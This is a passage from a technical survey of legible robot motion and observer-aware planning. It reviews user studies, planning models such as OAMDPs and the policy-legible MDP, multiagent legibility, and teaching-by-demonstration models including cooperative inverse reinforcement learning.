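Dragan and colleagues first tested whether the scores agree with people's judgements. They recruited 432 people online through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to watch slowed-down videos of a character reaching for one of two nearby objects. The character was a dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human whose head was out of frame so that the eyes gave no clue. Each character had one path that scored higher on predictability and another that scored higher on legibility.

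To measure legibility, the researchers asked viewers to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. Wrong answers scored zero, and correct answers scored higher the earlier they came. The legible paths averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73, whereas random guessing at random times would have averaged 2.5. The difference was statistically significant, but the choice of path explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. The legible paths' advantage was also smaller for the human character. Viewers usually identified the goal of the human's legible reach correctly but took longer to answer, perhaps because even a slightly odd human movement makes people hesitate.

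Other viewers first drew the path they expected, then watched the video and rated how well it matched, from 1 to 7. Predictable paths scored 0.8 points higher on average, but the advantage appeared only for the dot and the human. HERB's bent path matched expectations at least as well as its direct one. When the researchers asked five more people what they expected from HERB, each gave a different answer. One thought the hand was so big that it would have to avoid the other object, another that the arm was too stiff to reach straight, and another that the robot would grasp the bottle from above. The shortest path is therefore a good guess at what people expect from a dot, but a poorer one for an unfamiliar machine. Dragan and Srinivasa attribute the small effects mainly to the difficulty of finding the right cost function for each observer.

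*Generating Legible Motion* tested the trust region by using videos of the dot to compare the straight path with paths planned under cost limits of 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. The study recruited 320 people online and kept the answers of 297, each of whom saw one path in a 28-second video. Every path with a limit of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the straight one, and the path with a limit of 40 had the best average score. This time the choice of path explained about 20% of the variation in scores.

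Legibility levelled off at high limits, although Dragan and Srinivasa had predicted that it would fall again. At the highest limits, however, people either guessed the goal almost at once or waited until the end, so the scores gave little information about the middle of the movement. In a follow-up, 90 people watched only the first half of a path, named the goal, and rated their confidence. They were more confident and more accurate with a limit of 40 than with either the straight path or a limit of 320. The paper gives p = 0.45 for the difference in confidence between 40 and 320, which looks like a misprint, since its t-value of 2.43 with 57 degrees of freedom would give about 0.02.

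The clearest evidence that too much exaggeration confuses people came from another rating: those who saw the most exaggerated path were much more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal. This supports limiting the exaggeration, but the value of 40 comes from one simple scene and can't be assumed to suit a robot arm in a kitchen.

### People working beside the robot

*Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), by Dragan, Bauman and colleagues, tested whether legible motion helps people do a job with a robot, not just recognise its goal in a video. Each of the 18 participants put together tea orders with HERB in the same room. The robot reached for one of four coloured cups, and the participant had to work out which one and collect the matching ingredients from colour-coded bins.

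Each participant did the task with three kinds of motion, in a sequence that varied between people. Legible and predictable motion came from the planners described above. "Functional" motion came from a standard planner that searches randomly for any collision-free path. All the movements took the same amount of time. The main measurements came from the third of four orders, for which the experimenters had placed the cups close together and far from the robot.

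Participants recognised the correct cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. On the first order, where the cups were further apart, the two kinds of motion worked equally well, as the theory predicts for a scene with little ambiguity. Participants were by far the slowest with functional motion, but that comparison is less informative about ordinary planners because the researchers had generated several functional paths and chosen the least legible.

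Recognising the cup sooner did not clearly shorten the whole task. Fifteen of the 18 participants finished sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, but the average difference was not statistically significant. This may be because some participants, as seen in the recordings, guessed the cup early, started on the ingredients, and then looked back at the robot to check. Twelve participants preferred the legible motion. Participants' ratings of fluency and trust also tended to favour it, though not significantly, and their safety ratings hardly differed.

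Participants also rated the legible motion at least as predictable as the efficient, direct reach. Some described the direct reach as inefficient or thought it had first gone towards the wrong cup. Dragan and colleagues suggest that people came to see whichever motion made their work easier as the one they would have expected. To check, they showed videos of both motions to 16 people online who did not have to identify a cup. These viewers chose the direct reach as the better match to their expectations about 70% of the time. Asking people during a shared task whether a robot moved as expected may therefore partly measure how well the task went.

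The participants' ratings give little evidence that they thought the robot was signalling to them. When asked whether the robot could reason about making its target easier to predict, they rated predictable motion (5.11 out of 7) and legible motion (5.27) almost the same. This fits the observer model, in which a person interprets the movement as an attempt to reach something. But some participants recognised in their comments that the robot was changing its motion to make its goal clearer, and one compared the start of the legible reach to pointing at the cup.

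### Legible motion since 2025

More recent studies put people in roles that the 2013 model did not include. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, 60 people supervised a robot arm that placed coloured shapes in holes, and pushed the arm to a different hole when they thought it was heading for the wrong one. The researchers planned the paths with the 2013 legibility score and compared legible, predictable and deliberately misleading motion. They also varied whether the robot headed for the correct hole in 25% or 75% of trials.

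People withheld necessary corrections from a robot with a poor record and made unnecessary ones to a robot with a good record, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. People who put in more physical effort generally corrected the robot more precisely, but when the robot had a poor record, this link was weaker for legible motion than for predictable motion. With only ten people in each of the six conditions, these results need repeating, but they suggest that legible motion affects how people correct a robot as well as how quickly they name its goal.

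In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot while the robot infers what the person wants and helps. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) uses legible motion to show the person which goal the robot has inferred, so that the person can let it take over sooner. Users put in 27% less effort in a study with a physical robot and 47% less in a simulation study. That gap is a reason for caution about methods tested only in simulation, such as the planner in *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models*, which lets a designer set how legible a reaching movement is.

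Goyal and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 45 people, in which participants walked back and forth along a hallway, placing stickers on a pad at each end, while a wheeled robot came the other way. A pedestrian in a hallway already has a good idea of where the robot is going and mainly needs to know which side it will pass on.

Goyal and colleagues kept the Bayesian observer and changed what it infers. One version of the robot signalled its destination, and others signalled which side it would pass on. People moved more smoothly when the robot signalled the side, particularly if it updated its choice as they moved. They also rated this robot as more competent and less demanding to deal with. The 2013 score can therefore work in a new setting, but only if the designer chooses the right set of possibilities for the observer to consider.

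The second experiment added a distraction. Goyal and colleagues model the observer's inattention with a parameter λ that divides the cost: P(g | path) ∝ exp(−C/λ). A large λ has the same effect as a small β in the Boltzmann formula. In the limit, every intention looks equally likely, and the observer would learn nothing from legible motion. The distracted participants still walked smoothly past a robot that moved legibly, but their ratings of the robot did not consistently reflect the benefit.

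## Legible behaviour in multi-step and uncertain tasks

The planner for reaching movements shapes a single path whose outcome is certain, but other tasks consist of separate actions that can fail. Suppose a robot has blocks marked A, R, M and S, and an observer knows that it is spelling either ARMS or RAMS. The efficient plan begins by lifting S off the block beneath it, which makes sense for either word. Putting R on A first signals ARMS, because that move would only delay a robot spelling RAMS. But one time in ten, a block falls onto the table when the robot puts it down, so the robot can't rely on a fixed sequence of moves. It needs a policy for choosing what to do after an accident that takes account of what the observer believes by then.

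This example comes from *A Unifying Framework for Observer-Aware Planning and its Complexity* (Miura and Zilberstein, 2021), which proposes a general model for such problems, the observer-aware Markov decision process (OAMDP).

### A reward that depends on the observer's belief

An OAMDP has the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor of an ordinary MDP. It also has a set of *types*, which are the possibilities the observer is considering, such as different goals or abilities. A belief function maps any history of states and actions to a probability for each type. The reward, R(s, a, b), depends on the state, the action and the observer's belief b, so the agent can earn reward by changing what the observer thinks.

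The belief function can take any form, but Miura and Zilberstein mostly use the Bayesian observer of Baker and colleagues, who expects a Boltzmann-rational agent:

b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(a | s, θ) × P(s′ | s, a, θ)

Here b(θ) is the old probability of type θ and b′(θ) is the new one. The last factor cancels in ordinary goal inference, but it matters when the types differ in ability, such as when a clumsy robot drops blocks more often than a deft one. If the observer sees only where the agent ends up, the model sums the probabilities of all the actions that could have taken the agent there.

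To make the agent legible, the designer can set the reward to minus the distance between the observer's belief and the ideal belief, which gives the true type a probability of 1. With two goals, this distance is √2 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of the true goal. In the earlier grid example, going left twice and then up three times earns a total undiscounted reward of −0.22. Going up first earns −2.32, so an OAMDP planner would go left first.

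Miura and Zilberstein define explicability differently from the 2018 survey, whose definition assumes that the observer already knows the goal. They add a random agent to the types the observer considers, and penalise the real agent by the probability the observer gives to that type. Suppose the observer on the grid starts with equal probabilities for goal A, goal B and an agent that picks each of its three moves at random. After two moves to the left, A has a probability of 0.66 and the random agent 0.33. A third move to the left, past A's column, lowers A to 0.39 and raises the random agent to 0.61. When the observer considered only the two goals, the same move made A slightly more probable.

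Penalising the random type discourages exaggerated detours, which Dragan and Srinivasa had to limit by capping the cost of the path. In one of Miura and Zilberstein's mazes, an agent rewarded only for legibility detours south to show that it is not going to goal B. When the reward also includes explicability, the detour is smaller, because walking away from both goals makes the agent look random.

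Types can also describe what an agent is able to do. Suppose block R has an awkward shape, and the observer doesn't know whether the robot can handle it easily. A robot that can, and is rewarded for showing it, will pick R up and put it down again before starting on the word.

Predictability fits the OAMDP model less well. Under the definition from robotics, the most predictable path is the most efficient one, so the agent maximises the ordinary task reward and the observer's belief plays no part. Under a stricter definition, predictability is how well the observer could guess all the agent's remaining actions. An OAMDP would need a separate type for every possible trajectory to capture this, and the number of trajectories grows exponentially with the length of the task.

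### Why planning over beliefs is expensive

After the robot picks up R and puts it back, every block is where it started, but the observer now has evidence that the robot can handle R. A policy based only on the blocks' positions would pick R up again every time, so the planner has to choose actions using both the state and the observer's belief. These are enough if the observer is Bayesian, because the next belief then depends only on the current belief and the latest move, but an arbitrary belief function may require the whole history. Even a planner that tracks the belief may repeat the demonstration if the reward doesn't account for explicability, because each repetition makes the observer slightly more certain.

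Adding the observer's belief makes the problem much larger. An ordinary MDP solver stores one value per state, but the agent can reach the same state through different histories that leave the observer with different beliefs. An agent with three possible moves has 59,049 possible sequences of ten moves, even before counting random outcomes. Solvers for partially observable MDPs handle beliefs, but they require the reward to be a linear function of the belief, and a distance between beliefs is not linear. The belief in those models is also the agent's, whereas in an OAMDP it is the observer's.

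Miura and Zilberstein proved that the difficulty is partly inherent in the problem. With a Bayesian observer, deciding whether any policy can reach a given total reward within a given number of steps is PSPACE-complete. Such problems are among the hardest solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, and all known algorithms for them take exponential time in the worst case.

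The proof uses the observer's belief to store the values of variables. It starts from the known hard problem of deciding whether one player can make a logical formula true by setting some of its variables, whatever values the others take. In the corresponding OAMDP, the agent sets some variables and chance sets the rest. The observer has one type for each variable, and setting a variable to false reduces the probability of its type to zero. At the end, the reward function uses the belief to check whether the formula is true. Planning in this OAMDP is thus as hard as the logical problem. Planning is still NP-hard when the environment is deterministic and policies depend only on the state.

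These results are still an improvement on the most general approach, the interactive POMDP, in which several agents act and model one another. Solving one is thought to take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem. Miura and Zilberstein showed that an interactive POMDP reduces to an OAMDP under five assumptions:

- The observer only watches.
- The agent knows how the observer perceives and reasons.
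- The observer sees every state and action.
- The agent sees every state.
- The reward depends on the observer's belief in the way described above.

The method formally requires the agent to know how the observer reasons. Strouse and colleagues attributed this assumption, a "known model of an observer", to earlier work.

In experiments, an exact search algorithm failed to solve some problems within limits of one hour and two gigabytes of memory. An approximate method called UCT, which simulates many possible continuations and concentrates on the promising ones, improved on the efficient policy in every problem but one, where the efficient policy was already the most explicable. In one problem, a car had to show a pedestrian that it was aware of them, and the most legible policy was to brake at once until the car stopped. The running times exclude solving the ordinary task for each type, and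 no people judged the behaviour.

### Observers who see only part of the scene

A person in a building sees a robot only when it passes through the same room. Lepers, Thomas and Buffet (2025), in *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability*, extended the OAMDP to such cases. The agent still sees everything and also knows what the observer has seen. The observer receives an observation o at each step, which may be "nothing", and has to keep a probability for every possible state, including the agent's position and its goal:

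b′(s′) ∝ Σₐ O(o | a, s′) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) P(a | s) b(s)

From right to left, the terms give the old probability of each state s, how likely a Boltzmann-rational agent would be to take each action there, and where that action would lead. The factor O(o | a, s′) is the probability of observing o if the agent took action a and reached s′. The observer finds the probability of a goal by adding up the probabilities of all the states with that goal.

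With this update, not seeing the agent is also evidence. If an agent heading for the middle goal should have crossed a visible square by now, not seeing it there makes that goal less probable.

Lepers and colleagues also replaced the fixed type with a "target variable" that can change at every step. The target can be the agent's next action or next state, and the agent then loses reward in proportion to the chance that the observer's best guess is wrong. This makes predictability workable without needing a type for every trajectory. The new model covers every OAMDP that uses the Bayesian update above, and deciding whether a policy can reach a given reward is still PSPACE-complete.

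The experiments used mazes in which the observer could see only some of the squares. The table compares the observer-aware policy with the best policy for the ordinary task. Scores closer to zero are better, and the scores for legibility and predictable actions include a small penalty for each step.

| Aim | Observer-aware policy | Efficient policy |
|---|---|---|
| Legibility, left goal | −3.59 | −4.12 |
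| Legibility, middle goal | −3.10 | −3.56 |
| Legibility, agent noticed half the time | −3.02 | −3.26 |
| Explicability | −1.05 | −1.51 |
| Predictable actions | −1.61 | −3.41 |
| Predictable states | −2.46 | −8.40 |

The improvement over the efficient policy is modest for legibility and large for predictability. Lepers and colleagues emphasise the larger improvements over a noisier policy that sometimes makes mistakes, but the efficient policy is the more demanding test. Legibility also lengthened the trip to the middle goal from about 12 moves to about 20, judging by the step penalties.

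An agent heading for the left goal spent much of that time repeatedly stepping in and out of view at the leftmost visible square before moving on, because this made the modelled observer surer of the goal. It did not do this in a smaller maze, where the rest of the route was too short for the observer to stay unsure for long. In another maze, the observer noticed the agent in a visible square only half the time, and the agent chose a longer route with more visible squares.

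The modelled observer treats each step backwards as a random slip and each return as new evidence. A person who saw a robot repeatedly appear and disappear in a doorway might well think it was stuck. Lepers and colleagues did not test the behaviour on people, so it is unclear how much of the gain in legibility would carry over to human observers.

When the agent was rewarded only for predictable actions, it settled in a corner and kept choosing "down" without moving. The observer thought the agent was somewhere else, where "down" was the sensible move, and so guessed every action correctly. Adding the step cost made the agent go to its goal.

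### Scoring one action at a time

Planning over beliefs is expensive because the reward depends on the agent's history. Faria, Melo and Paiva (2022), in *Guess what I'm doing*, removed this dependence. Their policy-legible MDP solves the ordinary task once for each of N possible goals, which gives the value Qₘ(s, a) of every action for every goal m. If the true goal is n, the legible reward for an action is

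r(s, a) = exp(β Qₙ(s, a)) / Σₘ exp(β Qₘ(s, a))

The sum runs over the goals. The reward is almost 1 if the action is much more valuable for the true goal than for any other, and 1/N if it is equally valuable for all N goals. The reward depends only on the current state and action, so a standard MDP solver can find the policy that maximises it.

The method of Faria and colleagues does not track an observer's belief, but it still uses a simple model of an observer, although they write that it avoids explicit theory of mind. They interpret r(s, a) as the probability of the true goal given the action. An observer would reach this probability only if they considered the same N goals, thought them equally likely, knew how the task works, expected nearly optimal behaviour, and saw the state and the action. Faria and colleagues also show how to obtain their reward from the earlier belief-tracking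 method, by computing the belief in advance and changing the measure of distance between beliefs.

This simplified observer has no memory. Faria and colleagues justify this by pointing out that in an MDP, earlier states and actions do not affect the probability of the next action. That is true for an agent with a given goal, but the observer doesn't know the goal, and earlier actions are evidence about it.

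This often matters little, because the agent's position already reflects much of what it has done. On a grid with a reward of −1 per step, no discounting, β = 1 and goals equally far from the start, the formula gives exactly the same probabilities as Dragan and Srinivasa's observer. It is less accurate when one goal is nearer at the start. Suppose an agent in a corridor is six steps to the right of goal A and two steps to the left of goal B, and it steps left. A Bayesian observer with equal priors would give A a probability of 0.88, since stepping left would be a mistake for an agent heading for B. The formula gives A only 0.12, because the agent is still closer to B. However, an agent heading for A earns more by stepping left than by stepping right, so it still sets off towards A.

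The simplification greatly reduces computation. Faria and colleagues compared their policy-legible MDP with an earlier belief-tracking planner by Miura and colleagues, in mazes with 40 to 5,625 states and 3 to 10 goals. The policy-legible MDP always found a solution within the two-hour limit. The belief-tracking planner failed in 4–13% of tests in mazes with up to 100 states, and in 40–60% of tests in most of the other mazes. When the number of goals varied, each method scored better on its own measure of legibility, but the differences were not significant. The researchers dropped the slowest runs to balance the data, so the legibility comparison leaves out the hardest cases for the belief-tracking planner.

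They also tested whether legible actions help an IRL learner identify which of six goals an agent is pursuing. When the learner saw unconnected examples, each showing what the agent would do in a random state, it needed five legible examples to be right about 80% of the time, and seven from the efficient policy. The advantage disappeared after about 12 examples. When the learner saw complete trajectories, there was no significant difference between the policies. This fits the formula, which makes each action informative by itself, but someone watching a robot usually sees connected actions.

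People benefited from watching connected actions. In an online study, 150 participants each watched ten videos of a robot moving through a maze with six coloured goals, and stopped each video when they thought they knew which goal the robot was heading for.

| | Legible policy | Efficient policy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 85% | 70% |
| Average time to answer | 15.67 seconds | 18.22 seconds |
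| Confidence, out of 7 | 6.08 | 5.78 |

All three differences were statistically significant. A wrong answer counted as the full length of the video, so the time difference partly reflects the accuracy difference. The significance tests also appear to treat all 1,500 answers as independent, although each participant gave ten, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Even so, a difference of 15 percentage points is substantial, and it is direct evidence that a simplified observer model can make a robot's goal clearer to people.

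### Adjusting a policy that is already trained

Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, leave the agent's training unchanged and adjust its choices afterwards. They start with several trained policies, one of which, π, is the policy the agent is following. They then change the value of each action:

Q_leg(s, a) = Q(s, a) + α log P(π | s, a)

P(π | s, a) is the probability that the observer would assign to π after seeing action a in state s, if all the policies seemed equally likely beforehand. The logarithm is zero when the observer is certain of π and negative otherwise, so the agent is penalised for actions that are also likely under other policies. The weight α sets the size of the penalty. Because the observer compares policies instead of goals, the method also works for tasks with no final state.

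The penalty covers only the current action. The original Q(s, a) is still calculated as if the agent will follow its old policy afterwards, so the method cannot plan a detour that helps the observer several steps later. Like the policy-legible MDP, it also does not account for what the observer has already seen.

Persiani and Hellström tested the method on an agent that travels through tunnels with patches of four colours. The agent earns 1 for each cell of its own colour and loses 10 if it hits an obstacle, which also ends the run. The observer has to infer which colour the agent is collecting. The table gives averages over 200 runs. Legibility is the average probability the observer assigns to the correct policy after a single action, and rewards are shown as shares of the maximum available.

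| Penalty weight α | Legibility | Reward from own colour | Reward from other colours | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.87 |

An observer guessing at random among four policies would score 0.25, so the original behaviour revealed very little. The agent became more legible by keeping away from the other colours, although nobody had programmed it to do so. Most of the gain came by α = 1, and raising α to 5 added only 0.03 to legibility while increasing the share of runs ending in a collision from 5% to 13%. In some layouts, a high weight kept the agent off its own colour altogether, even with no obstacles in the way.

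The observer in this test used the agent's own trained network, and no people took part. The legibility scores therefore measure how well a copy of the agent would recognise the agent's policy. *The Mirror Agent Model* (Persiani and Hellström, 2022) turned this copying into a general design. The agent assumes that the observer has a probabilistic model with the same structure as its own, though the probabilities may differ. Comparing the goals in the two models measures legibility, and comparing the plans measures predictability.

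An agent can also use the design to choose what to say about its plan. In a user study, people guessed a robot's goal much sooner when it first mentioned the planned actions that the model rated most informative than when it listed its actions in order or in reverse order.

An agent can easily use a copy of its own model to represent the observer, but the copy is a poor guide when people see the task differently. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, which Persiani and Hellström presented at a workshop in 2021 and posted as a preprint in 2026, addresses this with a function that translates the agent's planning problem into the observer's version of it. For each goal in that version, the method divides the cost of the best plan by the cost of the best plan that includes the actions seen so far. A ratio of 1 means that the actions fit an efficient plan for that goal.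 An ordinary planner can compute both costs. In tests on standard planning problems, more legible plans were generally less efficient, and some kinds of problem allowed less legibility than others.

### Teams of agents

A teammate who understands the agent's goal sooner can start helping sooner, which may make up for the extra steps of a detour. *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two agents that have to meet at an exit, where only the leader knows which one. If the leader takes the shortest route, the follower can't tell two of the exits apart for the first five steps and has to trail behind, so the pair make 18 moves in total. A longer but clearer route lets the follower take a short cut, and the total falls to 16.

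Liu and colleagues object that the policy-legible MDP needs the optimal policy for the current goal before it can score actions. When several agents learn together, the best policy for each keeps changing as the others improve. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by giving an agent extra reward when its action brings its teammates' estimated belief closer to its true goal.

Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, kept the policy-legible reward but trained the team in two stages. First, all the agents learn to do the task efficiently together. Then the agents meant to be legible train on the legible reward, learning to respond to teammates whose efficient policies are now fixed. The method doesn't require every agent to be legible, an assumption that Faria and colleagues attribute to the method of Liu and colleagues.

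The researchers tested this on pairs of agents in two tasks, foraging and hunting moving prey. In the foraging task, the agents had to collect six food items on grids from 5 × 5 to 20 × 20 squares, and could pick up an item only by working together. The leader knew the order in which to collect the items, and the follower had to infer each target from the leader's movements. For each grid size, the researchers ran 250 simulations with a legible leader and 250 with an efficient one, using the same layouts and item order for both.

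In the foraging task, teams with a legible leader needed no more steps to collect all the food than teams with an efficient leader. The number of steps is a stricter measure than how quickly an observer recognises a goal, because in the tea-making study with HERB, quicker recognition did not clearly shorten the whole task.

However, the follower was a program that inferred targets by Bayesian reasoning from a model of nearly optimal behaviour, much like the observer modelled in the legible reward. A human teammate might interpret the leader's detours differently, or might not be watching when the leader makes them.

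## Acting to teach a learner that infers rewards

Knowing which exit a teammate is heading for is enough to predict its behaviour in one task. To predict what it would do in a different building, an observer needs to know its reward function, but many reward functions fit the same efficient behaviour. A teammate that wants the observer to learn the right one has to choose actions that rule out the others, much as a teacher chooses examples for a pupil.

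### Teachers and learners who model each other

Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths describe teaching as two connected problems. The teacher knows the correct concept h and chooses an example d according to how strongly it will lead the learner to h:

P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

The learner knows that the teacher is trying to help, and works backwards from the example using Bayes' rule:

P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) × P(h)

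The parameter α sets how strongly the teacher favours the best examples, much as β in the Boltzmann formula sets how strongly an agent favours the best actions. Shafto and colleagues set α to 1. They argue that a teacher who favours good examples, but doesn't always choose the best one, is less vulnerable to mistakes about what the learner already believes.

Each equation depends on the solution to the other. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who picks true examples at random, work out what the learner would conclude, update the teacher's choices, and repeat until nothing changes. The equations can have several solutions, and the starting point determines which one this procedure reaches. Shafto and colleagues don't claim that people carry out these steps mentally.

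Their appendix works through a small game equivalent to this one. Three squares are in a row, and the concept is an unbroken run of one, two or three of them. There are six possible concepts, all equally likely. The teacher points to two squares and tells the learner whether each belongs to the concept. If the concept is all three squares, the teacher has three true examples to choose from.

| Example | Probability at random | Learner's probability for "all three" | Teacher's probability after one round |
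|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right are both in | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Left and middle are both in | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Middle and right are both in | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The outer pair is the best example because it rules out every shorter run. The new probabilities in the last column are the learner's probabilities divided by their sum, 2.

The learner can also draw conclusions from examples the teacher did not give. Suppose the teacher says that the left square is in the concept and the right square is out. The concept could be "left only" or "left and middle", and a learner who thought the example was random would give each a probability of 1/2. But a teacher teaching "left only" has two other examples that would identify the concept with certainty, and after one round picks this one only a fifth of the time. A teacher teaching "left and middle" has no such example and picks this one a third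 of the time. The learner's probability for "left and middle" therefore rises to 0.63, and further rounds raise it towards 1.

Shafto and colleagues tested the model with a game in which the concept was a rectangle on a board. Eighteen students acted as teachers, and 87% of the points they placed inside the rectangle were in its corners, after an adjustment for area. Points outside the rectangle were nearly always close to its edge. Other students had to guess the rectangle. Those who believed that a teacher had picked the points drew rectangles with the points in the corners, whereas those who had picked the points themselves did not. The two groups saw different points, so their beliefs about a teacher may not fully explain the difference. A second experiment, about lines of different lengths, varied the examples and the learners' beliefs separately, and Shafto and colleagues report that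 the model fit those results well too.

### Showing a task and doing it

Ho and colleagues applied this model to demonstrations, with reward functions in place of concepts and trajectories in place of examples. The calculation starts with how a Boltzmann-rational agent would do the task under each candidate reward. It then works out what a Bayesian observer would infer from each trajectory j, and the demonstrator chooses accordingly:

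P_showing(j | R) ∝ P_observing(R | j)^α

This observer assumes that the demonstrator is simply doing the task, whereas the learner in the three-square game suspects that the demonstrator is teaching.

The formula also has no term for doing the task well, so the modelled demonstrator chooses actions only for their effect on what the observer concludes. Ho and colleagues keep the trajectories reasonable by limiting their length and excluding any that are too improbable under every candidate reward. When extra steps carry almost no penalty, the model predicts that a demonstrator will loop back to repeat a revealing move, like the agent that Lepers and colleagues' planner sent in and out of the observer's view.

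In the first experiment, 59 people moved through a grid with three possible goals. Half earned a bonus for reaching the stated goal. The others were asked to show the goal, and their bonus depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves. One goal was at the upper right and another at the lower right, so someone heading for the upper one would reveal it sooner by going up first than by going right first. People had three trials for each of the two goals where the model predicted a difference between the groups. Those asked to show the goal took the more revealing route on an average of 1.82 of the three trials, compared with 1.05 for the first group.

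The model predicted no difference for the lower-right goal, but people who were showing that goal swerved more often on the way. Ho and colleagues suggest that these participants were trying to signal that they were now heading straight for the goal. If so, people use signals that an observer who only compares efficient routes would miss.

In the second experiment, people had to convey a reward function with several parts. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a two-point penalty, which gave eight possible reward functions. White tiles were always safe, and a yellow tile ended the round with a reward. After everyone had learned the game, the researchers told them which colours were safe. They also told the showing group that another person would learn from watching their moves and apply that knowledge to a different grid. The analysis included 58 people.

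| Average behaviour | Doing the task | Showing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first such visit | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Returns to a tile already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

All three differences were statistically significant. People who were showing the task went out of their way to step on safe colours, even when a white tile would have done, and looped between the safe colours. Stepping on purple with no other reason to do so indicates that it is safe, whereas an efficient player might avoid purple either because it is dangerous or because it isn't on the way.

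Both groups won about the same number of points. Walking over safe tiles lost them no points, so the experiment does not measure how much reward people would give up to teach.

The teaching model fitted the showing group's moves better than a standard planning model did, even when the planning model allowed for random moves. The teaching model had four adjustable parameters and the planning model had one, which would normally favour the teaching model. But flexibility alone doesn't explain the result, because the planning model fitted the other group's moves better.

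Ho and colleagues then gave the demonstrations to an existing IRL algorithm, which looks for the reward weights that make the observed moves most probable. It learned weights closer to the true ones from showing than from doing, for both human and computer-generated demonstrations. The paper reports average distances for this comparison but no significance test. The algorithm was built to learn from people doing a task and had no information that anyone was teaching. The showing model assumes this kind of learner, which may explain why showing worked better.

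### A game in which only the human knows the reward

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues include the learner's later actions in the problem as well. In their cooperative IRL game, the reward that the human and the robot share is

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here, s is the state, a_H and a_R are the human's and the robot's actions, and θ describes the human's preferences. The human sees θ at the start, while the robot has only a prior probability for each value of θ. Both see the state and each other's actions. Because they share the reward, the human benefits from teaching whenever it makes the robot more useful later, and the robot benefits from learning. The designer doesn't have to add a separate reward for teaching or learning.

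A solution is a pair of policies that together earn the highest expected reward. Finding such a pair is generally extremely hard in cooperative games with private information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved it is exponentially easier here, because θ is the only thing one player knows and the other doesn't. The problem reduces to a partially observable MDP for a single agent, and the best policies depend only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. But the reduction assumes the two players can agree on a strategy in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept is unrealistic for people.

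The standard assumption in IRL is that the human demonstrates as an expert, earning as much reward as possible in the demonstration itself. An example about office supplies shows why this can be a poor way to teach. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The human first makes two items in any combination. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

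Suppose θ is 0.49, so the human likes staples slightly more. An expert would make two staples. A robot expecting an expert would conclude that θ is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25, and make 90 staples. If the human instead makes one of each, the robot concludes that θ is exactly 0.5.

| | Two staples | One of each |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the human's items | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| What the robot then makes | 90 staples | 50 of each |
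| Value of the robot's items | 45.9 | 50 |
| Total | 46.92 | 51 |

By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02 in the demonstration and gains 4.1 afterwards. This choice gives the highest total whenever 51 is more than both 92θ and 92(1 − θ), which is true for θ between about 0.45 and 0.55. An expert would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. The robot's conclusion that θ is 0.5 is slightly wrong, but it leads to the right action.

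Larger problems need an approximation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, like Abbeel and Ng, that rewards are weighted sums of features, and choose the demonstration τ that maximises

φ(τ) · θ − η ‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward collected during the demonstration. In the second term, φ(τ) lists the demonstration's feature totals, and φ_θ lists the average totals the robot expects from someone with preferences θ. The weight η sets how much reward the human will give up to bring φ(τ) closer to φ_θ.

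The researchers tested this in simulation on a grid where some areas were worth more than others. For the first half of each game, a simulated human steered the robot. The robot then started from a random position and acted on the rewards it had inferred. In one example, the expert demonstration went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned where the maximum was and little else. The instructive demonstration visited both good areas, and the robot's estimate of the rewards was much more accurate.

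Across 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, the instructive demonstrations improved all three measures: the reward the robot missed, the accuracy of the inferred rewards, and the similarity of the behaviour those rewards implied. The differences were highly significant with both 3 and 10 features. No people took part, so the experiment shows what a good teacher could achieve with this robot, but not whether human teachers would find such demonstrations.

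The robot's assumption about the human's reliability also affected teaching. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, while one that expects perfect behaviour can't distinguish between preferences that have the same best path. The robot came closest to the maximum reward when it expected a good but imperfect demonstrator.

Strouse and colleagues include the cooperative IRL paper among works that optimise behaviour against a known observer model. That description fits the grid experiment, where the simulated human responds to a robot that runs a fixed IRL algorithm. The observer model is exact because the observer is a program. The description fits the full game less well, because the solution determines both how the human acts and how the robot interprets the human. The learner modelled by Shafto and colleagues isn't fixed in advance either. Since the robot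 is the observer in cooperative IRL, better teaching by the human doesn't make the robot's behaviour easier to understand.

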